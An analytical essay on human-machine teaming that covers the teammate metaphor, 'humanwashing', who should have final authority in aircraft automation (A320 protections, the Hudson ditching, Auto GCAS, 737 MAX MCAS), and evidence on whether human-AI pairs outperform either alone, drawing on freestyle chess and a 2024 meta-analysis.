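The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the teammate metaphor is a mistake. The National Academies quote his question about machines presented as perfect teammates: "can designers deliver on this image or will users be misled, deceived, and disappointed?" People expect a human teammate to notice when they are in trouble and to understand the purpose of the job. An operator who expects the same of a machine may not check it enough. Shneiderman prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances", which make it clear that the machine serves human goals and that people remain in control.

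The teammate metaphor can also blur responsibility, because it implies that the machine shares the blame for a failure. If an operator and an "AI teammate" miss a survivor, the manufacturer can blame the operator, and the operator can blame the machine. Calling the machine a tool directs the question of responsibility to the people who built, bought and used it.

In reply, the committee points out that soldiers have long worked with birds and other animals, so a team need not consist only of people. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with search dogs and drones, which did not have to search as a person would. The committee also says that teammates need not have equal authority or responsibility, and it thinks the human should generally be in charge. It accepts that current AI falls well short of a good teammate, but thinks it is useful to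 state the criteria so that engineers can work towards them.

The comparison with dogs is a fairly good answer to the point about responsibility, since nobody holds a search dog accountable in place of its handler, but a weaker answer to the worry about deception. People have a rough idea of what a dog understands, whereas a machine's fluent speech can lead them to overestimate it. The committee's last point suggests a compromise. The word "teammate" can be useful in an engineer's list of requirements, where it describes a goal, but misleading in an advertisement, where it describes the product being sold.

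Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, whom the committee cites among the critics, doubted in 2007 that robots could meet the conditions of human teamwork. Their objection is serious because the Basic Compact requires members to give up some of their own aims for the team, and a search robot has none to give up. The robot can transmit "I am unable to continue" because a programmer anticipated that failure, whereas a human teammate can also report kinds of trouble that nobody anticipated.

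Teaming researchers concede much of this. The committee counts Klein, Feltovich and Woods, three of the five people who set out the ten challenges, among those who have made similar points to Shneiderman. Klein and colleagues also report an argument by Woods and Charles Billings that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, which will always make such teams hard to design. They therefore aim for a restricted compact. The committee similarly prefers to ask what each member, human or machine, must do, know and contribute. That is a reasonable basis for design, but it gives up part of what people ordinarily mean by a teammate.

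### Humanwashing

Calling a machine a teammate may exaggerate what it contributes. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticize the phrase "human in the loop" because it can exaggerate the human's part in AI systems that help make decisions about people, for example in healthcare or finance. Humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, means using such language to make a system look safe without saying what the human does.

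They argue that the phrase "in the loop" misuses an engineering idea. In a robot's control loop, information flows from the sensors to the controller, and instructions flow back to the motors. A system that recommends whether to grant a loan gathers information from many sources, but its decision does not normally return to them. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means only passing on information, without expecting the colleague to act. A company can therefore say that a person is in the loop and let the public believe that the person has control, when the person is only notified.

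Wilson and colleagues read the EU's data-protection rules as giving a right to an explanation only for decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. An organisation that adds a person to the process may therefore escape the duty to explain, however little that person does. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green, a researcher on governments' use of algorithms, who argues that policies requiring human oversight let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the resulting harm.

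An official who approves 400 computer recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to catch an obvious error, but it is hardly enough to examine a disputed medical history. If the official never overrules the computer, an outsider can't tell whether the computer is always right or the official has stopped checking.

Earlier work on teaming partly answers this paper's criticism. By the stricter definition, the official who merely approves is not part of a team, so the criticism doesn't apply to teaming itself. Wilson and colleagues ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. An interdependence table covers similar questions. To fill in a row for "reject a wrong recommendation", a designer would need to say what the official sees and how much time the official has.

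However, a company can misuse "human-machine team" as easily as "human in the loop", particularly while researchers define teaming so broadly. Another slogan does not help either. Shneiderman has suggested "computers in the loop", to put people at the centre, but Wilson and colleagues object that this keeps the misleading image of a loop and still hides the many ways people and machines combine.

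### What would change a design

Much of the dispute over whether machines should be tools or teammates is about wording. Shneiderman and the committee both want a person in charge who understands the machine and can control it. If one engineer called the search robot a supertool and another called it a teammate, both could design the same map display and the same question about obstacles. The word would still matter in training and sales because it affects how much people trust the robot.

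Some choices, such as whether the robot should monitor its operator, do depend on what kind of partner the designer has in mind. A designer who takes mutual observation seriously may want the robot to detect when the operator is overloaded and send fewer messages. But the steering assistant described earlier gave more help when the driver pulled hard on the wheel, whether the driver was struggling or leaving the lane on purpose. A robot that misread its operator could likewise withhold a message at the wrong moment.

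None of the five groups of requirements includes giving the robot a name or a human-sounding voice, so a designer can follow Shneiderman's advice on this point and leave both out. A line on the map can show the robot's planned route as clearly as a spoken sentence, without suggesting that the robot understands the rescue.

The hardest choice is whether the robot should dispute an order. Suppose it has 20 minutes of battery left and the operator sends it down a corridor that takes 15 minutes each way. A simple tool would go and run out of power on the way back. A robot built for goal negotiation would warn the operator and propose a shorter search. Even an "active appliance" could give the warning, so the disagreement begins if the operator repeats the order. The operator may have misread the battery gauge, or may have decided that a possible survivor is worth the loss of a robot. Designers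 can use an interdependence table to specify that the operator and robot must be able to see each other's reasons, but the table can't determine whether the robot should then obey.

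## Who has the final say when person and machine disagree

Dividing tasks cannot resolve the case of the search robot with 20 minutes of battery left. Its operator has heard the warning and repeated the order, so either the order or the robot's calculation has to prevail. Authority here means the power to decide what happens when a person's command conflicts with a machine's calculation.

Two systems can divide the work between person and machine in the same way and still differ in who has the final say. Suppose that in two airliners, the pilot moves the controls, and a computer moves the control surfaces and tracks the angle at which the wing meets the air. Each pilot pulls back so hard that the wing is about to stall. In the first aircraft, the computer holds the wing just short of the stall, however hard the pilot pulls. In the second, the controls become heavier, but a pilot who keeps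 pulling can stall the aircraft.

Designers can choose among four rules.

| Rule | Reason for it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The machine refuses unsafe commands (hard limit) | A frightened person can use the machine's full performance without having to judge where the limit is | The designer or a sensor may be wrong about what is unsafe |
| The machine resists, but the person can overpower it (soft limit) | The person may have a good reason to exceed the limit | A person who is mistaken can overpower it too |
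| The machine acts unless the person vetoes it | The work continues when the person is busy | The person may not have noticed the announcement |
| The machine acts only in the last seconds before a crash | By then the person is unlikely to have a good reason for carrying on | The machine may act too late |

The veto rule is level 6 of the ten-level scale, where the airliner turns north unless the pilot objects within 30 seconds. Aircraft in service provide evidence about the other three rules.

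### Hard and soft limits

*Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the Airbus A320's hard limits work. In normal law, the flight computers limit pitch and bank and prevent a stall. When the wing's angle to the air (the angle of attack) passes a threshold, the stick begins to command that angle directly. Pulling the stick fully back commands the largest angle the computers allow, and releasing it returns the wing to the threshold angle. A pilot who suddenly sees high ground ahead can therefore pull back as hard as possible without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall.

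Boeing chose soft limits for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. The controls resist when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees or slows towards a stall, but a pilot who applies enough force can continue. The resistance discourages the pilot and is also a warning they can feel.

Whether a hard limit is the better rule depends partly on what the pilot could gain by exceeding it. Past the stall angle, pulling harder produces less lift, so there is hardly ever a reason to go there. A hard limit on how sharply the aircraft may turn or pull up is more difficult to justify, because designers build in some spare strength and a pilot might sensibly risk bending the airframe to avoid a mountain.

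A hard limit also needs trustworthy measurements, which is why Air France 447 lost its stall protection along with its airspeed readings.

### The Hudson ditching

The accident report on the 2009 Hudson landing supports Cummings's view of the event as a success for collaboration, but it also describes a moment when the computer limited what the captain could do.

Ten seconds after the A320 hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet, the captain announced that he was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small generator that does not depend on the main engines. The checklist for losing both engines put this step much later, because Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, and the crew never got that far. According to the NTSB, without the generator the aircraft would not have stayed in normal law, the control mode in which the computer protects against a stall.

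That protection mattered because the captain flew more slowly than he intended, which the investigators attributed partly to stress and a very high workload. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above the stall. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but warnings about the ground take priority over it. Fifteen ground warnings sounded between 300 feet and the water, and they probably suppressed the speed warning.

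In the last 50 feet, the captain pulled the stick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact, but the computer reduced his command. The wing's angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the 17.5-degree maximum for the aircraft's weight and flap setting. FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the US aviation regulator's page on the accident, says that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose before touchdown. *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a thread on a pilots' forum, quotes a technical explanation that the software was damping the phugoid, a slow oscillation in which an aircraft trades height for speed and back again.

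At 125 knots and a descent angle of 3.4 degrees, the aircraft was sinking at about 12.5 feet per second. Airbus had assumed 3.5 feet per second when it certified the A320 for landing on water. It is hard to say how much the missing 3.5 degrees would have helped. The NTSB found that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance available for its weight and configuration at that moment, and attributed the difficulty of the flare to the low airspeed. Pilots who tried the landing in a simulator, expecting both engines to fail, descended too steeply in 11 of 12 attempts.

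The protection was probably worth having. It let a captain under extreme stress pull the stick to its stop without risking a stall, and a stall just above the river could have been far worse than a hard touchdown. All 155 people on board survived. So Cummings is right that person and machine supported each other, but in the last seconds the computer also had final control over how far the nose could rise. Airbus's training did not tell pilots that the software could do this, and the investigators recommended that it should.

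### Acting at the last instant

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) (Weber, 2024). The US Air Force addresses this problem with the automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS.

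The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously checks whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, using satellite navigation, a stored terrain map and a model of how the aircraft can manoeuvre. If it is, the system flies a recovery without any input from the pilot. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, adds that the pilot can override the manoeuvre.

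The designers did not want the system to interfere with the pilot's work, so it begins its recovery only "at the last instant", as AFRL describes it. Fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up ten seconds early would spoil their attacks, and pilots would soon want to switch it off.

Waiting also makes the pilot's intentions less important. Like the lane-keeping controller, Auto GCAS can't detect them, and in a dive still several seconds from the ground, the pilot could be attacking or could have blacked out. Once only an immediate pull-up will prevent a crash, the difference hardly matters, because a conscious pilot would want to pull up as well.

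The system's record is good. The U.S. Air Force reports that in tests that ended in 2010, it performed 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and in May of that year the Air Force counted the system's fourth save. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014 and claims that it can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths from flying into terrain.

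The developers and the operator counted these saves themselves. Their counts don't include unnecessary recoveries or any crashes the system failed to prevent, so they can't confirm the 98 percent. But each save is much firmer evidence than estimates of how many accidents airline crews prevent, because an automatic recovery is a distinct event that investigators can examine.

The rule suits this problem unusually well because the ground does not move, the map shows where it is, and pulling up is nearly always the right escape. A car about to hit a lorry, by contrast, may have several escapes, some of which lead into a cyclist or another lane.

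### Correcting earlier and more gently

A machine that waits until the last moment has to intervene abruptly. In *Safety with Agency* (2025), Oh, Lidard and colleagues from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute tested a gentler alternative on people driving a simulated racing car. They built a safety filter, software that passes on a person's commands but changes those that would lead to a failure.

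The filter relies on an estimate called V, which is roughly the smallest distance the car would keep from the track's edge or another car if it were driven as well as possible from now on. A negative V means that the car can no longer avoid leaving the track or hitting something. A second estimate, Q, gives the same distance if the car first carries out a particular command. The researchers trained neural networks on more than three weeks of simulated driving to make these estimates.

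They compared two filters. A last-resort filter leaves the driver alone until V falls to zero and then takes over completely. The new, human-centred filter checks the driver's steering, throttle and brake about 30 times a second. It chooses the command u that is closest to the driver's own and still satisfies

Q(x, u) ≥ γ · V(x)

where x is the state of the car and its surroundings. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, determines how quickly the safe distance may shrink. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and V is 2 metres. The driver can do anything that keeps at least 1.8 metres available. If the driver's command would leave only 1.5 metres, the filter substitutes the nearest command that leaves 1.8. At the next step the minimum is 1.62 metres, so the driver can keep approaching the edge, but more and more slowly.

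This rule never lets V fall below zero if the estimates are correct. Oh and colleagues did not prove that their networks' estimates were correct, and relied instead on the filter's low failure rate in practice. Both filters are hard limits that the driver cannot overpower, but they differ in when and how they act.

The experiment had 83 participants: 29 with the human-centred filter, 29 with the last-resort filter and 25 with no filter. Each drove unassisted for five minutes, then for ten minutes in their group's assigned condition, then unassisted for another five. Everyone was told that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so that believing they had help would not explain the results.

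Drivers with the human-centred filter had almost no failures and left the track significantly less often than those without a filter, though the number of collisions did not differ significantly. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, but drivers with the human-centred one felt more in control, found the drive smoother and were more satisfied.

The human-centred filter intervened more often than the last-resort filter, during 30.3 percent of the driving time compared with 19.7 percent. Its corrections were smaller, averaging 0.184 against 0.305 on a scale from −1 to 1 for each control. Correcting the driver "as little as possible" therefore refers to the size of each correction, not how often the filter intervenes. Oh and colleagues define a driver's agency by how closely the car's actions match the driver's commands. This definition favours their design, but the drivers'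 own ratings agree with it.

The comparison with unassisted driving is less conclusive. The researchers conclude that their filter did not reduce drivers' sense of control, based on a difference that was not statistically significant. But the unassisted drivers gave the highest average rating, and a moderate loss can easily go undetected in groups of fewer than 30 people. The researchers also warn that drivers might come to rely on the filter and fail to develop their own skill.

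A fighter pilot would probably object to a computer that adjusted the controls for almost a third of a flight. These drivers, most of whom had never raced, seem to have minded frequent small corrections less than rare large ones. Arrows on the screen also showed them the direction and size of every correction the filter made, whereas the captain who landed on the Hudson had no such display.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

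Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, the crews were trying to counter an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues explain what MCAS did and why the pilots found it so hard to understand.

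Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like the previous generation of the 737. When the flaps were up and the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. On the Lion Air flight, it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor on the left side, whose readings were wrong from take-off.

The 737 already had a defence against a stabiliser that moved when it shouldn't. If the pilot pulled the control column the opposite way, a switch under the cockpit floor stopped the stabiliser's electric motor. But MCAS was supposed to work while the pilot was pulling back, so the designers disabled that switch whenever MCAS was active. Pulling back would stop a faulty autopilot from lowering the nose, but not MCAS. Because the pilots couldn't tell which of the two was moving the stabiliser, they couldn't predict whether pulling would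 work.

The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed. A false stall warning shook the captain's control column throughout the flight, and other alerts indicated that the left and right instruments disagreed. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain raised it after each of 21 activations with a thumb switch on his control column, then handed over control without having mentioned this to the first officer. The first officer used the switch too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

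The pilots formally had the final say, since they could counter MCAS with the thumb switch or follow a procedure to disable it. But these overrides were of little use to a pilot who did not know what needed overriding. The pilots had to correct MCAS every time it activated, and a few uncorrected activations were enough to crash the aircraft.

But ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Barshi and colleagues write that the Ethiopian crew, who also crashed, supposedly knew about MCAS and had gone over the procedure for disabling it.

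Boeing had to change MCAS before the US regulator let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the column. Airlines also had to train pilots on it in a simulator. Comparing the sensors made MCAS more reliable and the training made crews aware of it, but the limits on how often and how far it can act are what let the pilots prevail over it.

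The 737 MAX accidents look like a case of engineers treating the operator as a disturbance. Each time the pilot correctly pulled the nose up, MCAS pushed it back down, as a cruise controller compensates for a hill. The designers had also disabled the switch that could have let the pilot stop MCAS by pulling back.

The purpose and design of MCAS, though, suggest that its designers did not see pilots only as a disturbance. Boeing built it to make the aircraft feel familiar to pilots, and the design depended on them to recognise and correct a failure. The evidence clearly supports the narrower criticism that the automation was hidden from its users, relied on one sensor and could repeat its mistake without limit, but it does not establish that the engineers thought pilots should be designed out of the system.

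The harm was much the same whatever the engineers thought. As a remedy, Barshi and colleagues suggest formally describing both how the machine works and how the pilot believes it works, then looking for conflicts before building it. A diagram of the floor switch would have shown that the same pull had two different effects. The designers could then have added a clear indication that MCAS was active.

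### Authority and responsibility

Pilots usually answer for a flight even when a machine made the decisive choice. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, objected to this arrangement at a conference covered by Aerospace America (2026). She argued that a person can delegate authority to a machine and later revoke it, but "the human cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome".

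The legal basis for Pritchett's argument is Part 91.3, a US aviation rule that makes the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much automation is in use, even if the pilot is on the ground. The rule also makes the pilot the final authority on the aircraft's operation, so the same person holds both authority and responsibility. Pritchett thinks automation has separated the two, because the machine acts as its designers chose while the person supervising it is accountable for the result. She wants automation to explain what it is doing and request help when it approaches its limits, which she says most systems cannot do.

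Pritchett may be right that a machine cannot bear responsibility, but one reply is that the pilot doesn't have to bear it either, because lawmakers can assign it to the company that built or operates the system. A driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible, and the French appeal court held Airbus and Air France to account for the loss of flight 447. On this view, Part 91.3 is a convention from a time when pilots controlled nearly everything, and the law should move responsibility to whoever now has the authority.

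The reply works well for a driverless taxi. It works less well where a pilot and a computer share control, because after a crash the company can point to the override and the pilot to the software. Both could be right, as they arguably were on the Lion Air flight.

Pilots can reasonably answer for an aircraft that has hard limits if they know what the limits are. Captains don't see the engines' maximum thrust as a loss of authority, because they can plan around it. But the captain over the Hudson had never been told in training about the reduction in his commands, and the Lion Air crew had never heard of the system they faced, so they could not plan around either. A company that keeps such things from its pilots has a weak claim that the pilots, rather than the company, should answer for what follows.

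## Whether people and machines do better together

Sharing authority between a pilot and a computer makes most sense if the two together do better than one of them would alone. Cummings ended her 2014 essay by claiming that a person and a computer working as a team are "far more powerful than either alone", especially under uncertainty. This is two claims, because a pair can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone. Synergy, the stricter standard, means that the pair does better than the better of the two alone.

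### The arithmetic of synergy

Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 850 right, while a person working alone would get 800 right. The person then sees each of the machine's answers and may change it. If the person corrects 60 of the machine's 150 errors but changes 85 of its right answers to wrong ones, the pair gets 825 right. That is 25 more than the person alone and 25 fewer than the machine alone. An employer who compared the pair only with the person working alone would see an improvement and miss that the machine does better alone.

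In general, let p be the share of questions that the machine gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair beats the machine only if

(1 − p) · c > p · s

In other words, the person's changes have to fix more answers than they break. For a machine that is right 85 percent of the time, the condition is 0.15c > 0.85s. A person who corrects 40 percent of its errors must then spoil less than about 7 percent of its right answers. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.4 percent, which is fewer than 4 of its 990 right answers. (If the person is the better partner, the pair also has to beat the person's own score.)

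How many of a machine's errors a person can correct depends on how often they both get the same questions wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the person in the example would be right on 120 of the 150 questions that the machine gets wrong. A referee who always knew which of them to believe would then get 970 right. But if the person is also wrong wherever the machine is wrong, the referee could get no more than 850 right.

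In real pairs, no one always knows which partner is right. If their errors are unrelated, the person disagrees with the machine on 290 questions and is right on 120 of them and wrong on 170. The pair does better than the machine alone only if the person is at least 1.4 times as likely to insist when right as when wrong. With the machine that is right 99 percent of the time, the person would be right in 8 disagreements and wrong in 198, so the ratio would have to be about 25, and few people can judge their own certainty that well.

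These figures are calculated, not measured. They give every error the same weight, whereas a cancer-screening programme may accept several false alarms to find one more tumour. They leave out the time and wages spent on checking. They also apply only when both partners answer the same questions. Many tasks can be split instead, as when the search robot measures a gap and its operator decides whether the warm object beyond it is a survivor. Such a task may be one that neither partner could finish alone.

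### One operator and four vehicles

Cummings offered two pieces of evidence for her claim. One was an experiment by her own group, published in 2012, in which a person guided several robots in a search. She wrote that the results were up to 50 percent better than when the automation worked alone.

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues put one person in charge of four simulated vehicles: a helicopter, a fixed-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed aircraft. The vehicles had to find and track moving targets and destroy the hostile ones. They divided the tasks through a kind of auction, in which each vehicle bid according to how much a task would improve its plan.

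A vehicle with time to spare searched for new targets, but planned only four waypoints ahead because the calculation grows exponentially with path length. The operator could compensate by marking a distant area the vehicles had neglected. The operator also identified targets, approved the use of weapons and decided whether to adopt each new schedule, but never steered a vehicle.

After about half an hour of training, thirty-one people each completed three ten-minute sessions, in which the system offered a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Cummings and colleagues analysed only the nine participants who had followed the instruction to evaluate the schedules when prompted. These nine changed about 30 percent of the schedules. For comparison, a single operator ran 27 sessions, accepted every schedule, usually within half a second, and never marked an area to search.

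| Measure | Difference made by the nine active operators |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, no significant difference at 120 |
| Targets found | More at every interval, by over 20% and up to 50% |
| Keeping track of found targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The "up to 50 percent" figure refers to the number of targets found, one of four measures. The pattern is believable because deciding where an undetected target might be takes judgement, while following a known one takes rapid calculation. The operators were also busy only 44 percent of the time on average, well below the 70 percent at which earlier research found that performance drops.

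The choice of participants weakens the result considerably. The nine performed significantly better than the other 22, so the experiment estimates how much a capable and cooperative operator adds. An organisation that hired all 31 would probably gain less, and might even see performance fall. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) examined the differences between the groups in a companion paper, which the later paper cites for the finding that operators who refuse to work with the automation can make the whole system perform worse.

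The baseline also included a person, since the system needed somebody to identify targets and approve weapons. The experiment therefore compared an active operator with a passive one, rather than with a machine working alone. It didn't test a person working without the planner, although nobody would expect one person to schedule four vehicles by hand as quickly.

The operators may have helped partly by making up for the experiment's own settings. The planner could usually produce an improved schedule every ten seconds, but the researchers held schedules back to control the timing. Without active guidance, the vehicles searched more area as the interval between schedules grew, and at 120 seconds the operators no longer had an advantage in area searched. A planner that could calculate further ahead might also have sent vehicles to the neglected areas by itself. Still, the active operators found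 more targets at every interval, which is evidence that guiding this particular planner helped.

Giving operators more control does not reliably increase that benefit. The same group later let operators adjust what the scheduling algorithm counted as a good plan (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*). The extra control raised operators' confidence but made no significant difference to how well the mission went.

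### Freestyle chess in 2005

Cummings's other example was a chess tournament. In her account, two novices with three computers beat the Hydra chess computer and grandmasters who had one computer each. The result was remarkable, but some of these details are wrong.

The former world champion Garry Kasparov came up with the idea of such contests. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes a 1998 match in which he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each consulted a computer during play. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, so it helped Topalov more.

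The 2005 tournament was "freestyle", so entrants could use any computers, books or human advisers. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, entered as ZackS. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), ZackS finished a full point ahead of everyone else in both the qualifier and the main event. The pair then beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov in the final, although he had help from computers and a strong colleague.

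ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that some opponents of ZackS, the winning team of amateurs, were rated 1,000 points higher. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated that much lower would expect to score about one point in 300 games, so the amateurs could not have won without their computers.

Cramton and Stephen contributed more than the word "novices" suggests. Cramton had played for about nine years and coached a school team, and Stephen had played more than 10,000 games with chess engines, the programs that choose moves. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, based on experience or the engines' consensus. Each then explored different lines, and when one found a promising line, they examined it together on several engines. They knew how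 each engine evaluated particular types of position. They also tried to overcome the "horizon effect", an engine's inability to detect anything just beyond the depth of its search.

Their only win in the four-game final shows how they worked. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games, and months earlier he had found a strong pawn advance in a correspondence game. Later in the game, nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move. The pair moved their queen instead, expecting to force Dobrov's queen onto a worse square before he could advance his central pawns. Nobody can tell from one game whether the engines' move would have been worse.

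Other entries allow a rough comparison between teams and machines. A Hydra with 16 processors scored 3.5 out of 8 without human help. A larger one, with human intervention, scored only 4, and its team attributed this partly to new software they had not fully tested. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. An unaided program on an ordinary four-processor machine also reached the quarter-finals, but then lost heavily to a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

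Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a "better process" had beaten both a strong computer and a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The claim about the strong computer fits the results well. The claim about the strong human is a plausible reading of one final, which the amateurs won with one win and three draws. No strong grandmaster tried the amateurs' process with the amateurs' preparation, so we can't tell from the tournament whether the amateurs won because of their process or their knowledge of openings and engines. Kasparov also says that several groups of grandmasters used several computers at once, which contradicts Cummings's account.

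The story has become less accurate in other retellings too. In *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018) call it perhaps the best practical example of a human-machine team, but they describe the supercomputers and grandmasters as opponents who had not formed teams. This omits the most interesting part of the result, which is that the amateurs' hardest opponents were other teams.

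### Chess teams as the engines improved

Teams kept winning for a while. A team running Hydra won the second freestyle tournament in 2006, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. Two Czech players with computers won the fourth that October, according to Nickel's *Xakru is the new Freestyle Champion*.

By June 2007 the advantage was much harder to see. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a main event with 112 entries, about half of them engines playing alone. Five of the ten entries that qualified for the final were also engines playing alone, so engines qualified at about the same rate as teams. An unaided engine on 32 processors came first, no grandmaster qualified, and ZackS came 54th.

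The entries had different hardware, so the result is not a clean test. The teams may also still have had some advantage in avoiding losses, since none of the five that qualified lost a game, while three of the five engines lost one each. Many players wanted a tournament with more time per game, mainly because they thought it would give people a better chance to contribute.

Later tournaments allowed more time, but there were few. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) reports on a contest among 30 invited specialists in freestyle, engine and correspondence chess, with 90 minutes per player plus 15 seconds a move. Entrants could choose their own tools, so their scores reflected their hardware and software as well as their skill. In a forum history, the pseudonymous Ozymandias (2019) counts only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the previous decade, the last in 2017.

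Some chess players still believe that a person and a machine together play better than a machine alone. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* argues that the strongest player in the world is a person with a dedicated machine and an opening repertoire built up over years. It claims that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would have struggled to win a single game against such an opponent. Nobody had played that match, so the claim is a guess. The claim also concerns correspondence chess, in which a player may have days to consider each move and can use years of private analysis.

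Kasparov described a similar period for matches between people and computers, which he thought were interesting only from 1994 to 2004 because computers went quickly from too weak to too strong. Human-computer teams also seem to have had an advantage for a limited period, which began later and was ending by 2007 in games with fast time limits. As engines improved, they made fewer errors for a person to correct, while a person's mistaken corrections did as much harm as before.

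### The 2024 meta-analysis

A chess tournament is a single contest in an unusual game. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), pooled the results of 106 experiments on many tasks, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons between the combination and whichever of the two did better alone.

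On average, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of that size would move someone from the middle of a group of 100 down about nine places. The combinations did better than people alone on average, so AI usually helped the people, but it did not usually produce synergy.

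The average combines different results for different kinds of task. Combining people and machines lowered performance when the task was to make a decision, but combinations did significantly better when the task was to create something, such as a text. Far fewer of the experiments tested creation, so the result for creative tasks is less certain. One possible explanation for the difference is that creative work is easier to split. A person can supply the idea and let the machine produce a draft, whereas in a decision task both often answer the same question.

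The result also depended on which partner was stronger. The combination beat both people and the AI working alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person to a stronger AI made the result worse. This fits the arithmetic, because a person who is good at a task can better tell the machine's right answers from its wrong ones, and a strong machine leaves fewer errors to find.

This evidence contradicts Cummings's claim as a general statement. The meta-analysis is weaker evidence against a narrower claim about well-designed teams. In most of the experiments, a person saw an AI's output and then made the final decision. Few resembled the search robot, whose designers worked out what each partner should contribute. The comparison also puts the combination at a statistical disadvantage. When two partners have similar true ability, chance will put one of them ahead in a given experiment,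 and the combination has to beat that inflated score.

The average is also partly out of date, because AI has improved greatly since those experiments. Better AI should outperform people on more decision tasks, and on tasks where it did so in the experiments, combinations did worse than the machine alone. But more capable systems can also explain an answer or request missing information, which might help people correct them. Researchers have to measure which effect is larger for each task.

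### Faster decisions in the US Air Force

Much of the current enthusiasm for human-machine teams comes from the military, and some of it is about speed. In June 2025, a US Air Force training squadron in Nevada tested AI software that helps crews manage an air battle. The exercise was part of a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The software worked out which actions against a threat were possible, permissible and desirable, and the crew then decided what to do.

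According to Aerospace America, the crews made decisions in one-seventh of the time, on average, dealt with significantly more of the dilemmas they faced, and came up with better solutions.

The reported improvement warrants caution. The article comes from a professional committee that exists to promote human-machine teaming. The Air Force had also already settled on the approach it was testing. Two months before the exercise, it published a doctrine note in which it said it would use AI through such teaming. The article does not give the number of crews, describe how they worked without the software, or quantify the improvement in their solutions.

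Even a well-documented sevenfold gain would not establish synergy. The reported comparison is with slower decisions, not with the software acting by itself, which might have been faster still. (There are strong reasons not to let software choose whom to attack, but they are reasons of law and ethics and do not depend on the speed.)

Speed can also change the number of errors. A hypothetical crew makes 10 decisions an hour and gets 9 right. With the software it makes 70, but checks each one less carefully and gets 56 right. It makes about six times as many good decisions and 14 times as many bad ones. Commanders might welcome that for decisions about which radar to switch on, but not for decisions about which aircraft to shoot down. Readers could judge this trade-off only if a report of the exercise gave the error rate as well as the time.

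### Conditions that favour a team

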